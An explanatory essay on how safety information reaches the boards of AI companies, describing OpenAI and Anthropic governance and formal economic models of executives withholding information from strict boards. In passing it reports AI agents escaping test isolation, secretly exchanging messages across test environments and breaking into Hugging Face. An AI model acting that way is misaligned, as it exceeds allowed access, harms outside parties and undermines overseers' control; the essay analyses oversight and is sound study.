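# Why AI Company Executives May Withhold Safety Information from Boards That Monitor Them Closely

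## How boards work and how safety information reaches them at AI companies

A board of directors is a small group with final authority over a company, including the power to appoint, pay and dismiss its chief executive. Directors meet several times a year while executives run the company every day, so executives know far more, including unwelcome facts such as a product fault or a bad test result. When an executive is found to have hidden such information, the usual remedy is closer supervision, with more outsiders on the board and more questions in its meetings. But closer supervision also gives executives a reason to say less, because a director who learns of a bad test result can use it to overrule an executive's plan. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this problem formally and concludes that a board on friendly terms with management can be the better choice.

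At the companies that build the most capable AI models, the unwelcome news may be that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or has broken out of a test environment. Whether the board hears of it can then affect people outside the company.

### What directors do and what they can see

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and the leaders hire and manage everyone else. Directors monitor executives by checking their decisions and overruling them where the board disagrees. They also advise executives, helping them decide well while leaving the decision to them.

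The same directors advise and monitor the chief executive, often in the same meeting, and they need the same facts for both. If a chief executive tells the board that a new model is much better at hacking than expected, a director with a background in security may offer useful advice, but the board may also order the company to hold the release. The chief executive can't ask for the advice without supplying the facts, and can't take them back if the board starts considering a veto.

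Company law and stock exchanges rely heavily on independent directors, board members who are not employees and have no material tie to the company or its executives. OpenAI's own board decides what counts as such a tie, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, observed that Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the only director from management, which satisfies a narrow reading of independence. The campaign also argued that most of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgment, such as running companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

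Independent directors, who have no other connection to the company, know less about what happens inside it than management does. They aren't there when a test fails or when staff discuss it afterwards, they usually have other jobs, and they work from papers that management wrote. The gap is wide even on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that oversees safety there. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any staff of its own.

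Two arrangements can narrow the information gap, which is how much relevant information the executive has that the board can't learn without that executive. In an executive session, the directors hold all or part of a board meeting without the company's executives. With a direct reporting line, an officer such as the head of risk or audit answers to the board as well as to the chief executive. If a company has neither, almost everything the directors learn comes through the chief executive, whose work they are judging.

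### The route upward

Suppose an unreleased OpenAI model escapes its sealed environment during a hacking test and reaches the open internet. This is a safety incident, an unplanned event in which an AI system or its safeguards failed or behaved dangerously. It also bears on a capability result, a finding from a planned test of what a model can do, because a model that can escape is probably a better hacker than its testers assumed. OpenAI's published procedures for both show who handles the finding as it moves toward the board.

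Someone must notice a safety incident before the board can learn of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, lists automated monitoring, employee reports, user complaints, and calls from regulators or the press as ways an incident may come to light. Engineers hold most of the power at this stage, and they may have used it weeks earlier, when they chose which tests to monitor and how unusual a reading must be to trigger an alert. An employee who sees something strange can also ignore it. In September 2026, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was rolling out a new internal process for raising safety issues.

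An alert then goes to responders, who follow OpenAI's incident response plan to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams should know. A response team looks for the root cause, scope and impact. Responders can end the matter by closing the ticket, hold it back until they finish investigating, or play it down by grading it as minor. They can do any of this in good faith, because people who handle alerts see many false alarms.

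Safety staff judge what the escape implies about the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for judging dangerous capabilities, requires automated evaluations of every covered model before deployment. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how a reader interprets them. The escape would belong among those observations, but staff decide how prominently to present it when they draft the report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper research. Asking for more research is often the right response to a puzzling result, but it is also a respectable way to delay a conclusion. It is disputed who now does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times*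 report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, along with OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, can do so without the group's participation, and can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The flow of safety information to the board is most restricted at this point, because directors depend largely on what the executives bring them.

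At OpenAI, written records make it harder to keep information from the board, at least for capability results. The company has committed to documenting the reports the group receives and the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. A chief executive who kept such a result from the board would therefore be hiding something that much of the staff could read. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would put some findings in writing well before a release decision.

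According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership briefs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee receives regular reports on technical assessments and monitoring after release. It also has regular contact with the safety and security teams, so executives are not its only source. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, but these powers are useful mainly when the committee already knows there is something to ask about.

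OpenAI has published less about how its board learns of incidents. The description of incident handling in its Frontier Governance Framework covers triage, response teams and reports to outside authorities, but includes no step for informing the SSC or the board. The internal response plan may well include one. Material changes to the framework do go to the SSC, so under the published text the committee would hear of a significant change to the incident rules but might not hear of an incident.

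The full board gets periodic briefings on safety and security, and it can reverse a decision or order a different course. By the time a finding reaches the board, several groups have summarised it, and any of them, including the committee, can soften it by choosing what to pass on.

### Withholding and upward loss

If the directors in this example hear nothing, there are two possible explanations, which look the same to the board. One is withholding, in which an executive knows something relevant and chooses not to tell the board, or tells it late or only in part. The other is upward loss, in which the information never reaches the executives because staff below them miss it, misjudge it or do not pass it on.

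Safety information can fail to reach a board because an executive withholds it or because it never reaches the executive, and the two failures have different causes and need different fixes. Adams and Ferreira's argument is only about withholding. If a responder closes an alert without telling anyone, the executive cannot weigh whether to disclose it, and a friendlier board would not have kept it open. Better monitors and clearer rules on severity might have. But better monitors would help little if the chief executive read every alert and told the board about none of them.

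Some safety information seems to have been lost on its way up the company before OpenAI's July 2026 security incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May that agents in supposedly separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what this meant; in late June, responders linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". Neither fact shows that an executive knew about the problem and kept quiet.

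Some cases are hard to classify as either withholding or upward loss. An executive can deliberately avoid learning about problems by understaffing the monitoring team or making life unpleasant for people who bring bad news. This counts as upward loss because the definitions depend on what the executive knows, even though the executive caused it and may have had the same motive as one who withholds. If the chief executive delegates release decisions to a deputy, the deputy's knowledge counts as an executive's knowledge. Otherwise, delegating those decisions would be enough to keep a case from counting as withholding. Neither term applies when a board committee learns of something and the other directors do not, because that failure is among the directors.

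Assessing any particular episode therefore requires establishing what the executives knew and when they knew it. Outsiders can seldom do that without internal records or sworn testimony.

### The bodies at the top in late 2026

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. The foundation controls the company, which is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Under the agreement with California, the foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

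The SSC belongs to the foundation and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power. The California agreement also provides for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract, so, as Not For Private Gain points out, outsiders do not know how broadly the company interprets "safety and security". The Safety Advisory Group has no comparable power. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the group's role, predates the restructuring and refers to a single board. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would update the text.

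The two boards have mostly the same members, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Until September 2026, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC, was the only director who sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. That month the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the SSC. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment brought the number of directors who sit only on the foundation's board to two, the minimum that the Delaware commitments set for late October.

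Because the two boards overlap so much, an executive who withholds something from one in effect withholds it from the other. Kolter's information rights only partly solve this. As chair of the SSC, he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get on safety. But these rights don't cover information that management withholds from the directors. The foundation has a stronger right to ask for access to the company's employees, research and models, and its own board decides what is reasonable if the two sides disagree. To use that right well, the foundation still has to know where to look.

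Two sets of voters elect Anthropic's single board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects and can remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering. A company that the seven co-founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, put the split at four seats for the Trust and three for the other shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, both sit on the board that monitors them, and Daniela Amodei chairs it.

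A majority of seats does not always mean a majority of votes. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that in October 2026, before the offering, one of the Trust's four seats was vacant and the chief executive had the power to break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

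The Trust's powers mostly concern who sits on the board. Anthropic says the Trust also advises the board and leadership. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes its right to advance notice of certain key board actions. None of these powers lets the Trust halt a release. It is unclear whether even the board has the last word on releasing a dangerous model. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for deferring to the board. The trustees are also further removed from information about the models than the directors they choose.

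Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Alphabet's directors have legal authority over it. They also oversee search, advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars. A safety finding has to pass through the laboratory's own leaders and then Alphabet's executives before it reaches those directors, which adds a layer at which someone can lose it or withhold it.

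## The basic model: why an executive tells a strict board less

An executive deciding whether to withhold information has to guess how the directors would use it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, models this decision as a trade-off in which sharing information gets the executive better advice but raises the risk of being overruled. In the model, the executive tells the board everything if its independence is at or below a certain level, and nothing if it is more independent than that.

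The model concerns a single unusual decision, because a board has little advice to offer on routine ones. Suppose a medical device maker finds a fault in a new product and must decide how long to delay the launch, from no delay to a full year.

### Who moves when

The owners move first and choose the board's independence, I, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model, independence means the directors' willingness to oppose the chief executive, not their legal status. A board full of outsiders would still have a low I if its members found confrontation painful. A friendly board is one with a low I.

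The executive then learns a fact, θ (theta), which in the example is the nature of the fault. With probability c, only the executive learns θ and must choose whether to tell the board. Otherwise, the board also learns it on its own. So c measures the information gap between the executive and the board.

Next the directors try to work out ε (epsilon), the project that would be best for the owners. In this example, ε is the ideal delay in years, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The directors can work it out only if they know θ. If they don't know what is wrong with the device, they can't judge how long a repair will take, and their best guess is the midpoint, six months. The executive knows θ but can't find ε without the directors' expertise. The directors also choose how intensively to monitor, which the model measures as π, the probability that the board succeeds in taking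 over the decision.

Finally someone picks the project, y. The board does so with probability π. Otherwise the executive does, after hearing the board's advice.

The owners lose (y − ε)², so doubling the size of a mistake quadruples their loss. The executive prefers the project ε − g, where g is the executive's bias. In the example, they would like to launch g years too early. They also gain b, their control benefits, if they keep the decision. According to Adams and Ferreira, executives value control because they may enjoy it for its own sake and because losing it publicly can lower their standing with subordinates and in the market for chief executives. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who wrote in 2002 that overruling a chief executive by formal vote is "tantamount to firing the CEO".

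Directors share the owners' loss but also bear a personal cost of opposing the executive, π²/(2I). It rises steeply as they push harder and is lower for a more independent board.

### What the board's advice is worth

The way to solve the model is to start at the end. Suppose the directors know the ideal delay but the executive has kept control. The directors can't just state the delay, because the executive would subtract g. They would be tempted to overstate it by g, but the executive would expect that and discount the figure. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in such a conversation the better-informed side reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in, and the other side acts on that.

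The number of intervals, N, is the smallest whole number that is at least

−½ + ½√(1 + 2/g)

With a bias of g = 0.05, or about 18 days, this comes to 2.7, so there are three intervals. The first covers delays of up to about seven weeks, the second runs to about 24 weeks, and the third covers the rest of the year. An executive who hears "the middle one" takes its midpoint, 0.3 of a year, subtracts 0.05 and launches after three months. At each boundary, the directors would be equally happy with the executive's response to either neighbouring message, so they never have a reason to lie about the interval.

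After hearing the advice, the executive is still uncertain about ε. The variance that remains is

σε² = 1/(12N²) + g²(N² − 1)/3

which is about 0.0159 in the example. Without useful advice the variance is σM² = 1/12, or about 0.0833. In more familiar units, advice cuts the executive's typical error about the ideal delay from fifteen weeks to under seven. The difference, σM² − σε², is about 0.0674, and it is the whole of what the executive gains from better advice.

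### Why an informed board overrules more often

One step earlier, the directors choose how hard to fight for the decision. If a board that knows ε wins control, it picks exactly ε and the owners lose nothing. If the executive keeps control, the owners lose σε² on average because the advice was vague, and another g² because the executive leans toward an early launch. Winning is therefore worth σε² + g² to an informed board. Directors push until the cost of pushing slightly harder, π/I, equals that gain, so

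π = I(σε² + g²) if the board is informed

An uninformed board has less to fight for. If it wins, it orders a six-month delay and the owners lose σM² on average. If it loses, the executive decides without useful advice and the owners lose σM² + g². The board knows no more than the executive about the right answer, and all it can achieve by taking over is to remove the executive's bias:

π = Ig² if the board is uninformed

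With g = 0.05, a fully independent board (I = 1) has a 1.84% chance of overruling the executive if it is informed and a 0.25% chance if it isn't. Telling the board therefore makes this about seven times as likely.

The two rates differ by Iσε², entirely because the board's advice is vague. An informed board intervenes mostly because it knows the right answer and can't convey it to the executive. If directors could convey ε perfectly, σε² would be zero, and informing them would not make them more likely to take over. The vagueness need not be tactical, though. Adams and Ferreira note that honest advice would have much the same effect if the executive misread it.

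### When the executive stays silent

The executive can foresee all this before deciding whether to speak. Write π₁ for the informed board's chance of taking over and π₀ for the uninformed board's. The executive's expected payoff from telling is

−σε² + b + π₁(σε² − g² − b)

and from silence it is

−σM² + b − π₀(g² + b)

Each starts with what the executive gets if they keep control, and then adjusts for the chance of losing it. Substituting the two monitoring rates and subtracting the second payoff from the first makes the g² terms cancel. The executive tells the board if

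σM² − σε² + Iσε²(σε² − b) ≥ 0

This condition contains two gains and one loss. The first gain, from better advice, is σM² − σε². The second, Iσε² × σε², is much smaller and arises because an executive who is going to lose the decision would rather lose it to a well-informed board. The loss is Iσε² × b, the extra chance of losing control multiplied by the value of control to the executive.

Only the last two terms depend on I. If b is larger than σε², greater independence makes telling less attractive, and the executive stops at

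I′ = (σM² − σε²) / (σε²(b − σε²))

The executive tells any board with independence up to I′ and no board above it. (If b is no larger than σε², they tell every board.)

With g = 0.05 and control benefits of b = 10, I′ is about 0.42. An executive who values control half as much (b = 5) withholds nothing until the board's independence exceeds 0.85. At b = 3 the formula gives 1.42, which is above the top of the scale, so the executive tells even a fully independent board everything. In this example, an executive with b below about 4.25 never withholds information, however strict the board is.

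At b = 10, a board with independence of 0.42 hears about the fault and overrules the executive 0.8% of the time. If the owners replace it with a fully independent board, the executive stops telling the board about the fault, and in the cases where only the executive knew about it, the new board overrules 0.25% of the time. The stricter directors are more willing to intervene, but they do so about a third as often, and without the executive's information they have to guess whether they should.

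The executive's bias matters as well as their attachment to control. The table keeps b at 10 and changes g.

| Bias, g | Advice intervals | Remaining variance, σε² | Overruling by an informed board (I = 1) | Overruling by an uninformed board (I = 1) | Cut-off, I′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0065 | 0.7% | 0.04% | above 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 1.8% | 0.25% | 0.42 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 3.3% | 0.64% | 0.22 |

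An executive who nearly agrees with the board gets precise advice and runs little extra risk by asking for it. As the disagreement grows, the advice gets vaguer and the board has more reason to intervene, so the executive tolerates less board independence.

Once g reaches a quarter, the interval formula gives N = 1. The directors then can't tell the executive anything the executive would believe, so their advice is worthless. In that case σε² equals σM², the top of the fraction is zero, and I′ falls to zero. For any executive whose control benefits exceed σM², telling a board with any independence raises the risk of losing the decision without improving the advice. Adams and Ferreira set this case aside because a board whose advice is useless doesn't really have two roles. The case is still useful because it shows that this executive tells an independent board anything only to get its help.

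### What the owners can do about it

The directors might promise to leave the decision alone if the executive is frank with them. But they choose how hard to monitor after they have heard the news, and by then keeping the promise no longer suits them. Owners can avoid this problem by choosing directors who won't want to break such a promise. Boards change slowly, so a friendly board is a believable commitment to light monitoring.

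I′ is the highest level of board independence at which the executive still shares information. If I′ is 1 or more, the owners appoint a fully independent board, the executive tells it everything, and the owners get both full monitoring and good advice. If I′ is below 1, the owners must choose between a board with independence of exactly I′, which the executive will still talk to, and a fully independent board, which will hear nothing when only the executive has the information.

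Adams and Ferreira show that monitoring then follows a rough U-shape as control benefits rise. Suppose that g = 0.05 and that in one decision out of 500 only the executive knows the relevant fact (c = 0.002). While b is below 4.25, the owners choose full independence and the board overrules 1.84% of the time. As b rises further, they have to appoint increasingly friendly boards to keep the executive frank, until at b ≈ 7.1 independence is down to 0.6 and overruling to 1.1%. Past that point, the owners would lose more from having a friendlier board than they would gain from the executive's frankness, so they return to a fully independent board and monitoring jumps almost to its old level.

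The right-hand side of the U disappears once the information gap is large enough, because the owners then never choose a board that the executive would tell nothing, whatever the control benefits. Adams and Ferreira prove that this threshold exists but don't calculate it. In the example, it is about a 0.5% chance that only the executive knows the relevant fact. If the chance is 1% or more, the owners do best with a friendly board whenever a strict one would hear nothing.

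The recommendation is so strong because, in this model, the owners lose little by giving up most monitoring but much more when the board is uninformed. At b = 10, replacing a fully independent, informed board with a friendly, informed one raises the owners' expected loss from 0.0181 to 0.0183, while replacing it with a fully independent board that hears nothing raises the loss to 0.0858. The recommendation would weaken if overruling were more common or if a strict board could find things out for itself.

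The directors might also commit to rules, such as spending limits, before they ask the chief executive for a report. *The value of board commitment* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2021) studies this approach and finds that it improves communication if the directors stay the same. But owners who know that the board can commit itself may appoint more hostile directors, and communication can then be worse than before.

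### Separate boards for advice and supervision

The executive faces a dilemma because the directors who give advice can also overrule the executive's decision. The model therefore gives a reason to split the board into one group that advises and another that supervises. If the advisers cannot overrule the executive, the executive can confide in them and get the full benefit of better advice without risking control. Making the supervisors more independent then does no harm, because the executive does not confide in them.

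European company law already provides for two-tier boards, in which a supervisory board is separate from the management board. *Unpacking Board Model Choice in Europe* (Gelter and Siems, 2026) lists Germany, Austria and Poland among the countries that require this structure for public companies, and Spain, Sweden and Ireland among those with a single board. More than half of EU member states let companies choose. Supporters of two boards usually argue that a separate body controls management better, while supporters of a single board usually argue that information flows faster when executives and outsiders sit together. Adams and Ferreira complicate the second argument, because sitting together may lead the executive to share less.

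Two boards can't improve on one if control benefits are low enough for the executive to tell a fully independent single board everything, because the owners then already have full information and full monitoring. Otherwise the choice depends on the size of the information gap. Suppose the advisers keep what they hear to themselves and the supervisors are fully independent. The supervisors then know θ only in the share of cases, 1 − c, where they find it out unaided. In the rest they should leave the decision to the executive, because a blind guess would do more damage than the executive's biased but well-advised choice. On these assumptions, two boards beat one friendly board if 1 − c is larger than I′. With g = 0.05, this requires an information gap below about 0.58 at b = 10 and below about 0.15 at b = 5.

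So two boards suit companies where executives gain a lot from control, and a single friendly board suits companies where the executive knows much that nobody else does. French companies seem to choose in roughly this way (Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues, 2014, *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards*). But habit also plays a large part. Gelter and Siems counted only 93 two-tier boards among some 15,000 French public companies, against about 13,000 out of 17,000 in the Czech Republic. In earlier work, they found that even new companies tend to stick with whichever model their country had before it allowed a choice.

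The two-board design helps the company make better decisions, but it doesn't remedy withholding from the supervisors, who know no more than they did before. The executive speaks freely to the advisers because they don't pass the information on. If they started reporting to the supervisors, the executive would face the original dilemma again. Committees can partly separate the two roles within a single board. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee already does part of a supervisory board's work, but its members also sit on the full board and vote there.

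### How much the assumptions matter

Adams and Ferreira rule out punishing every silence, which would seem to be a simple solution because the executive in the model always knows θ. They argue that directors spend little time at the company and may not know what there is to be told. One could formalize this by supposing that sometimes nobody has learned anything, so a silent executive may be innocent. If that happens often enough, punishing silence isn't worthwhile. Adams and Ferreira assume this without building it into the equations.

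The argument is convincing for information that directors don't know to ask about, such as a fault that nobody outside the device company's engineering team has heard of. It is weaker for scheduled reports. Directors who know that the product went through a safety trial in March, for example, can ask for the result and penalise a refusal. The model also leaves out dismissal and the possibility that an executive can prove some facts, which would make withholding them look suspicious.

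In the model, the executive must also either reveal θ truthfully or say nothing, and can't mention the fault while making it sound minor or hold the news back until after the launch. The board's advice, by contrast, can be vague. Real executives often withhold information in these partial or late ways. A model that allowed for this would probably replace the sudden drop at I′ with a gradual decline, which would also make it less dangerous for owners to choose a board that is slightly too strict.

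A bigger omission is that a strict board in this model never investigates for itself. Directors who monitor harder fight harder for control of the decision but learn nothing more. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu describe this kind of monitoring as a "power struggle". In their own model, which they summarise in *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), the board can also gather information itself. A hostile board puts more effort into gathering it, while a friendly one learns more from the chief executive. Friendly boards are then best when the chief executive is well informed, and hostile ones when the chief executive isn't. This leaves Adams and Ferreira's conclusion more or less intact for facts that only the executive could reveal, but may reverse it for facts that a determined director could find in the files.

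*Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2024) gets the opposite result by changing where the executive's information comes from. Its chief executive wants to expand the company but has no private knowledge at the start. When a project is new to the company, the chief executive designs the study that will assess it, and so in effect decides how good a project must be to earn a favourable report. An easygoing board will approve anything with a favourable report, so the chief executive sets a low standard that poor projects can meet too. A very cautious board would reject a project despite a favourable report based on that standard, so the chief executive has to set a higher one, which makes the report more useful. In this model the best board is either neutral or very cautious, and never keener on expansion than the owners.

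The two models describe different stages. Gregor and Michaeli's model applies when executives are deciding what to find out, and a demanding board helps then. Adams and Ferreira's model applies once an executive has the answer. Only then can the executive actually withhold it, and a demanding board would make that problem worse. The same board may face both situations over a single product.

Boards very rarely overrule the executive in the model. In the main example, even a fully independent and fully informed board does so less than 2% of the time. At the largest bias that Adams and Ferreira allow, one twelfth, the rate is still only 3.5%. These low rates result from measuring projects on a scale from 0 to 1 and from choosing a simple formula for the directors' costs, so their resemblance to rates in real boardrooms is a coincidence. *What do boards really do?*, an analysis of minutes from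 eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, found that boards disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time, but that figure covers every issue the boards discussed, whereas the model is about one unusual decision.

Because the board so rarely overrules the executive, the executive withholds information only if they value control very highly. The threshold, b ≈ 4.25, is about fifty times the average loss from deciding with no advice. But b measures the value of control relative to the executive's own stake in the project, so it can be large even when control is worth much less on the company's scale. An executive who owns 1% of the shares, and cares about the project only through them, bears a hundredth of any loss. For that executive, b = 10 means that control is worth 0.1 on the company's scale, slightly more than the 0.083 the company loses on average when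 nobody has useful advice. This suggests that giving the chief executive more equity would help. *Biased Boards* includes this remedy, which in its model often goes together with a friendly board.

If opposing the executive were ten times less burdensome for directors, an informed, fully independent board would overrule the executive 18% of the time, and the dividing line at which the executive starts to withhold would fall from b ≈ 4.25 to 0.44. The theory doesn't establish which figure is closer to a real company. The model proves that a stricter board can be told less and leave the company's owners worse off, but not how often this happens or how much the owners lose. Adams and Ferreira thought it would be difficult to test how much managers tell their boards, and suggested testing instead whether board independence and monitoring vary with executives' private benefits as the U-shape predicts.

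## What changes the executive's choice: dismissal, proof and other sources of advice

In the basic model, an executive who speaks frankly risks only having the board take over one decision. In practice, the board can also dismiss the executive, who may be able to get advice elsewhere. Directors can set rules in advance, look for information themselves, or treat silence as an admission. These possibilities can increase or decrease how much a strict board hears.

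### Fear of dismissal

A 2003 draft of *A Theory of Friendly Boards* uses a different model from the published version. In the draft, the executive worries about being fired. The company is deciding whether to enter a new market, and the executive has formed a view of whether conditions there are good or bad. Able executives always judge conditions correctly, while less able ones do so with probability p, which is between a half and one. Nobody, including the executive, knows which kind this executive is, but the directors think highly enough of the executive to keep them unless new information emerges.

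After the project decision, the board investigates with probability π. An investigation always uncovers the true conditions, and with probability t it also shows directly whether the executive is able. If it doesn't, the directors can still compare the true conditions with the executive's forecast, but only if the executive shared it.

Suppose 70% of executives are able, the others misread conditions 40% of the time, and an investigation reveals ability directly one time in five. If the board investigates a silent executive, that executive has a 6% chance of losing the job. Sharing the forecast adds the risk of being caught in an error, which is (1 − t)(1 − q)(1 − p), where q is the share of able executives. The total rises to 15.6%. (The draft prints a larger expression for the added risk, but this one follows from its own rule for when the board dismisses.)

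In the 2003 draft, as in the published model, the executive tells the board nothing if the intensity of investigation is above a cut-off. In the published model, an executive who agreed with the board about the project would have no reason to hide anything, but in the draft the executive may withhold information even though the two sides agree completely about the project. The executive may withhold good news as well as bad, because a report of good conditions exposes the executive to the same check as a report of bad ones.

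Shares can overcome this fear. The executive keeps them after dismissal, so a weak executive gains as a shareholder from being replaced. If the stake is large enough relative to the benefits of the job, the executive always speaks. A higher t also helps, because directors learn less about the executive from the forecast when they can judge ability directly.

The argument assumes that the executive's job is already safe, so new information can only endanger it. An executive whom the directors already plan to replace has a reason to share new information, because nothing else could change their minds.

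Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *Information Disclosure and Corporate Governance*, point out that disclosure can harm managers even if they keep their jobs, because it changes how others see them, and that managers may care about this because they own shares. Equity may therefore do less to prevent withholding than the 2003 draft implies, at least where news given to the board soon reaches the market.

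An executive can also leave a board poorly informed by giving it imprecise information. Song and Thakor (2006), in *Information control, career concerns, and corporate governance*, modelled a chief executive who proposes projects and controls the precision of the information that directors use to screen them. Career concerns sometimes lead the executive to make that information less precise. The directors also worry about their careers, which distorts their recommendations in ways that vary with the economy. During upturns, the executive sometimes prefers a less able board.

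### Advice from AI

Executives share information with a board partly to get its advice, so they have less reason to share if they can get good advice elsewhere. They could always hire consultants, but AI advice costs almost nothing and they can get it without the board knowing. Ferreira and Li worked out the consequences in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2025, revised August 2026). Daniel Ferreira also co-wrote the friendly-boards model.

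In their model, the executive works to find a promising deal and then has to assess it. Without AI, half of the deals turn out to be too hard, and the executive knows this from checking their own answer. A stuck executive has three options:

- ask the board, which gets the assessment right with probability 1 − η (eta), the shortfall being the cost of distracting directors from compliance work
- ask an AI system, which gets it right with probability κ (kappa), lower than the board's
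- submit an answer they know is wrong.

Only a stuck executive asks the board for help, so the board learns from the request that the executive is probably less able than a replacement. With probability π, the board is tough and dismisses the executive, who then loses B, the private value of keeping the job for a second period. The executive earns a bonus, w, for a correct assessment.

Without AI, a stuck executive asks the board if

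(1 − η)w ≥ πB

so the bonus they can expect with the board's help must be worth at least the risk to their job. With AI the condition becomes

(1 − η − κ)w ≥ πB

because the executive now counts only the amount by which the board's advice is better than the AI system's.

Ferreira and Li illustrate this with η = 0.4, κ = 0.2, B = 0.048 and an effort cost of 0.02. Before AI, the owners do best with a bonus of 0.04 and a board that is tough half the time. If the executive then gets the AI system and nothing else changes, asking the board is worth 0.048 to a stuck executive, while quietly using the AI system and keeping the job is worth 0.056, so the executive would stop asking at least some of the time.

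If the bonus stayed the same, the owners would have to reduce the chance of a tough board to 0.33 to keep the executive sharing information. They reduce it further, to 0.28. A safer job is more attractive, so the owners can pay a smaller bonus of 0.033, but the smaller bonus makes the board's help less valuable to the executive.

Because the owners adjust, the executive keeps consulting the board and never uses the AI system for this purpose. The system's availability still causes harm, because the company keeps weak executives it would otherwise have replaced. The chance of dismissal after the first period falls from 25% to 14%. The executive doesn't benefit, since the lower pay cancels out the extra job security.

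AI can also make the executive better at assessing deals. If it extends the executive's own reach in assessing them by half, the owners choose a still friendlier board, which is tough only 23% of the time. But the added skill raises the company's profit because the executive gets stuck less often.

Giving the directors AI as well would have to improve their advice a lot to offset a system that solves only one in five of the executive's hard problems. At the lower bonus, the directors' success rate would have to rise from 60% to 92% before a stuck executive would again consult a board that is tough half the time. If AI raised their success rate by 20 percentage points, the executive would accept at most a 42% chance of a tough board, still below the original 50%.

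AI might instead help directors discover the problem for themselves. In the model, this does not change the executive's decision. Directors who discover the problem help with it and, if they are tough, dismiss the executive, just as they would after a confession. An executive who prefers silence therefore loses nothing by risking discovery.

Discovery would affect the executive's choice if it brought an extra penalty for concealment. With the original bonus, a board that is tough half the time and a one-in-five chance of discovery, a penalty worth two-thirds of B would be enough to make the executive speak. Ferreira and Li accept that disclosure would be easier if contracts could penalise proven withholding, but they exclude such penalties because the problems in their model are too complex to specify in a contract beforehand.

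Ferreira and Li's results also depend on the board giving better advice than the AI system. As κ approaches 1 − η, the executive will consult only a board that almost never dismisses anyone, and once κ exceeds 1 − η, the executive doesn't consult the board at all. Ferreira and Li cite some evidence that executives are turning to AI. In an international survey, adoption by top executives rose by more than half in 2025, and chief executives used AI more often than their colleagues. They also cite experiments in which people who had an AI answer available largely stopped saying "I don't know". The experiments are suggestive, but in a boardroom, unlike in an experiment, admitting ignorance can get someone dismissed.

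### Rules set in advance and boards that investigate

The directors in Ferreira and Li's model discover things with a fixed probability, whereas Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2019) let directors choose how hard to look. The algebra is in a 2016 draft of their paper, *Biased Boards*. In their model, the board chooses the size of an investment, and the executive wants to invest more than is best for the owners. The best size is 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the executive has a hint that is right with probability q. If the directors can't find the answer themselves, they ask the executive, who may lie.

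The executive tells the truth if their preferred investment differs from the board's by no more than q − ½, where q is the probability that the executive's hint is right. If the hint is right 70% of the time, the gap can be at most 0.2. An executive who wants to overspend by 0.25 would exaggerate to a neutral board, and the directors would ignore the report. If the owners appoint directors who want to overspend by 0.05, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the executive is truthful. The directors' bias lowers the owners' payoff by 0.00125, but the information raises it by 0.02.

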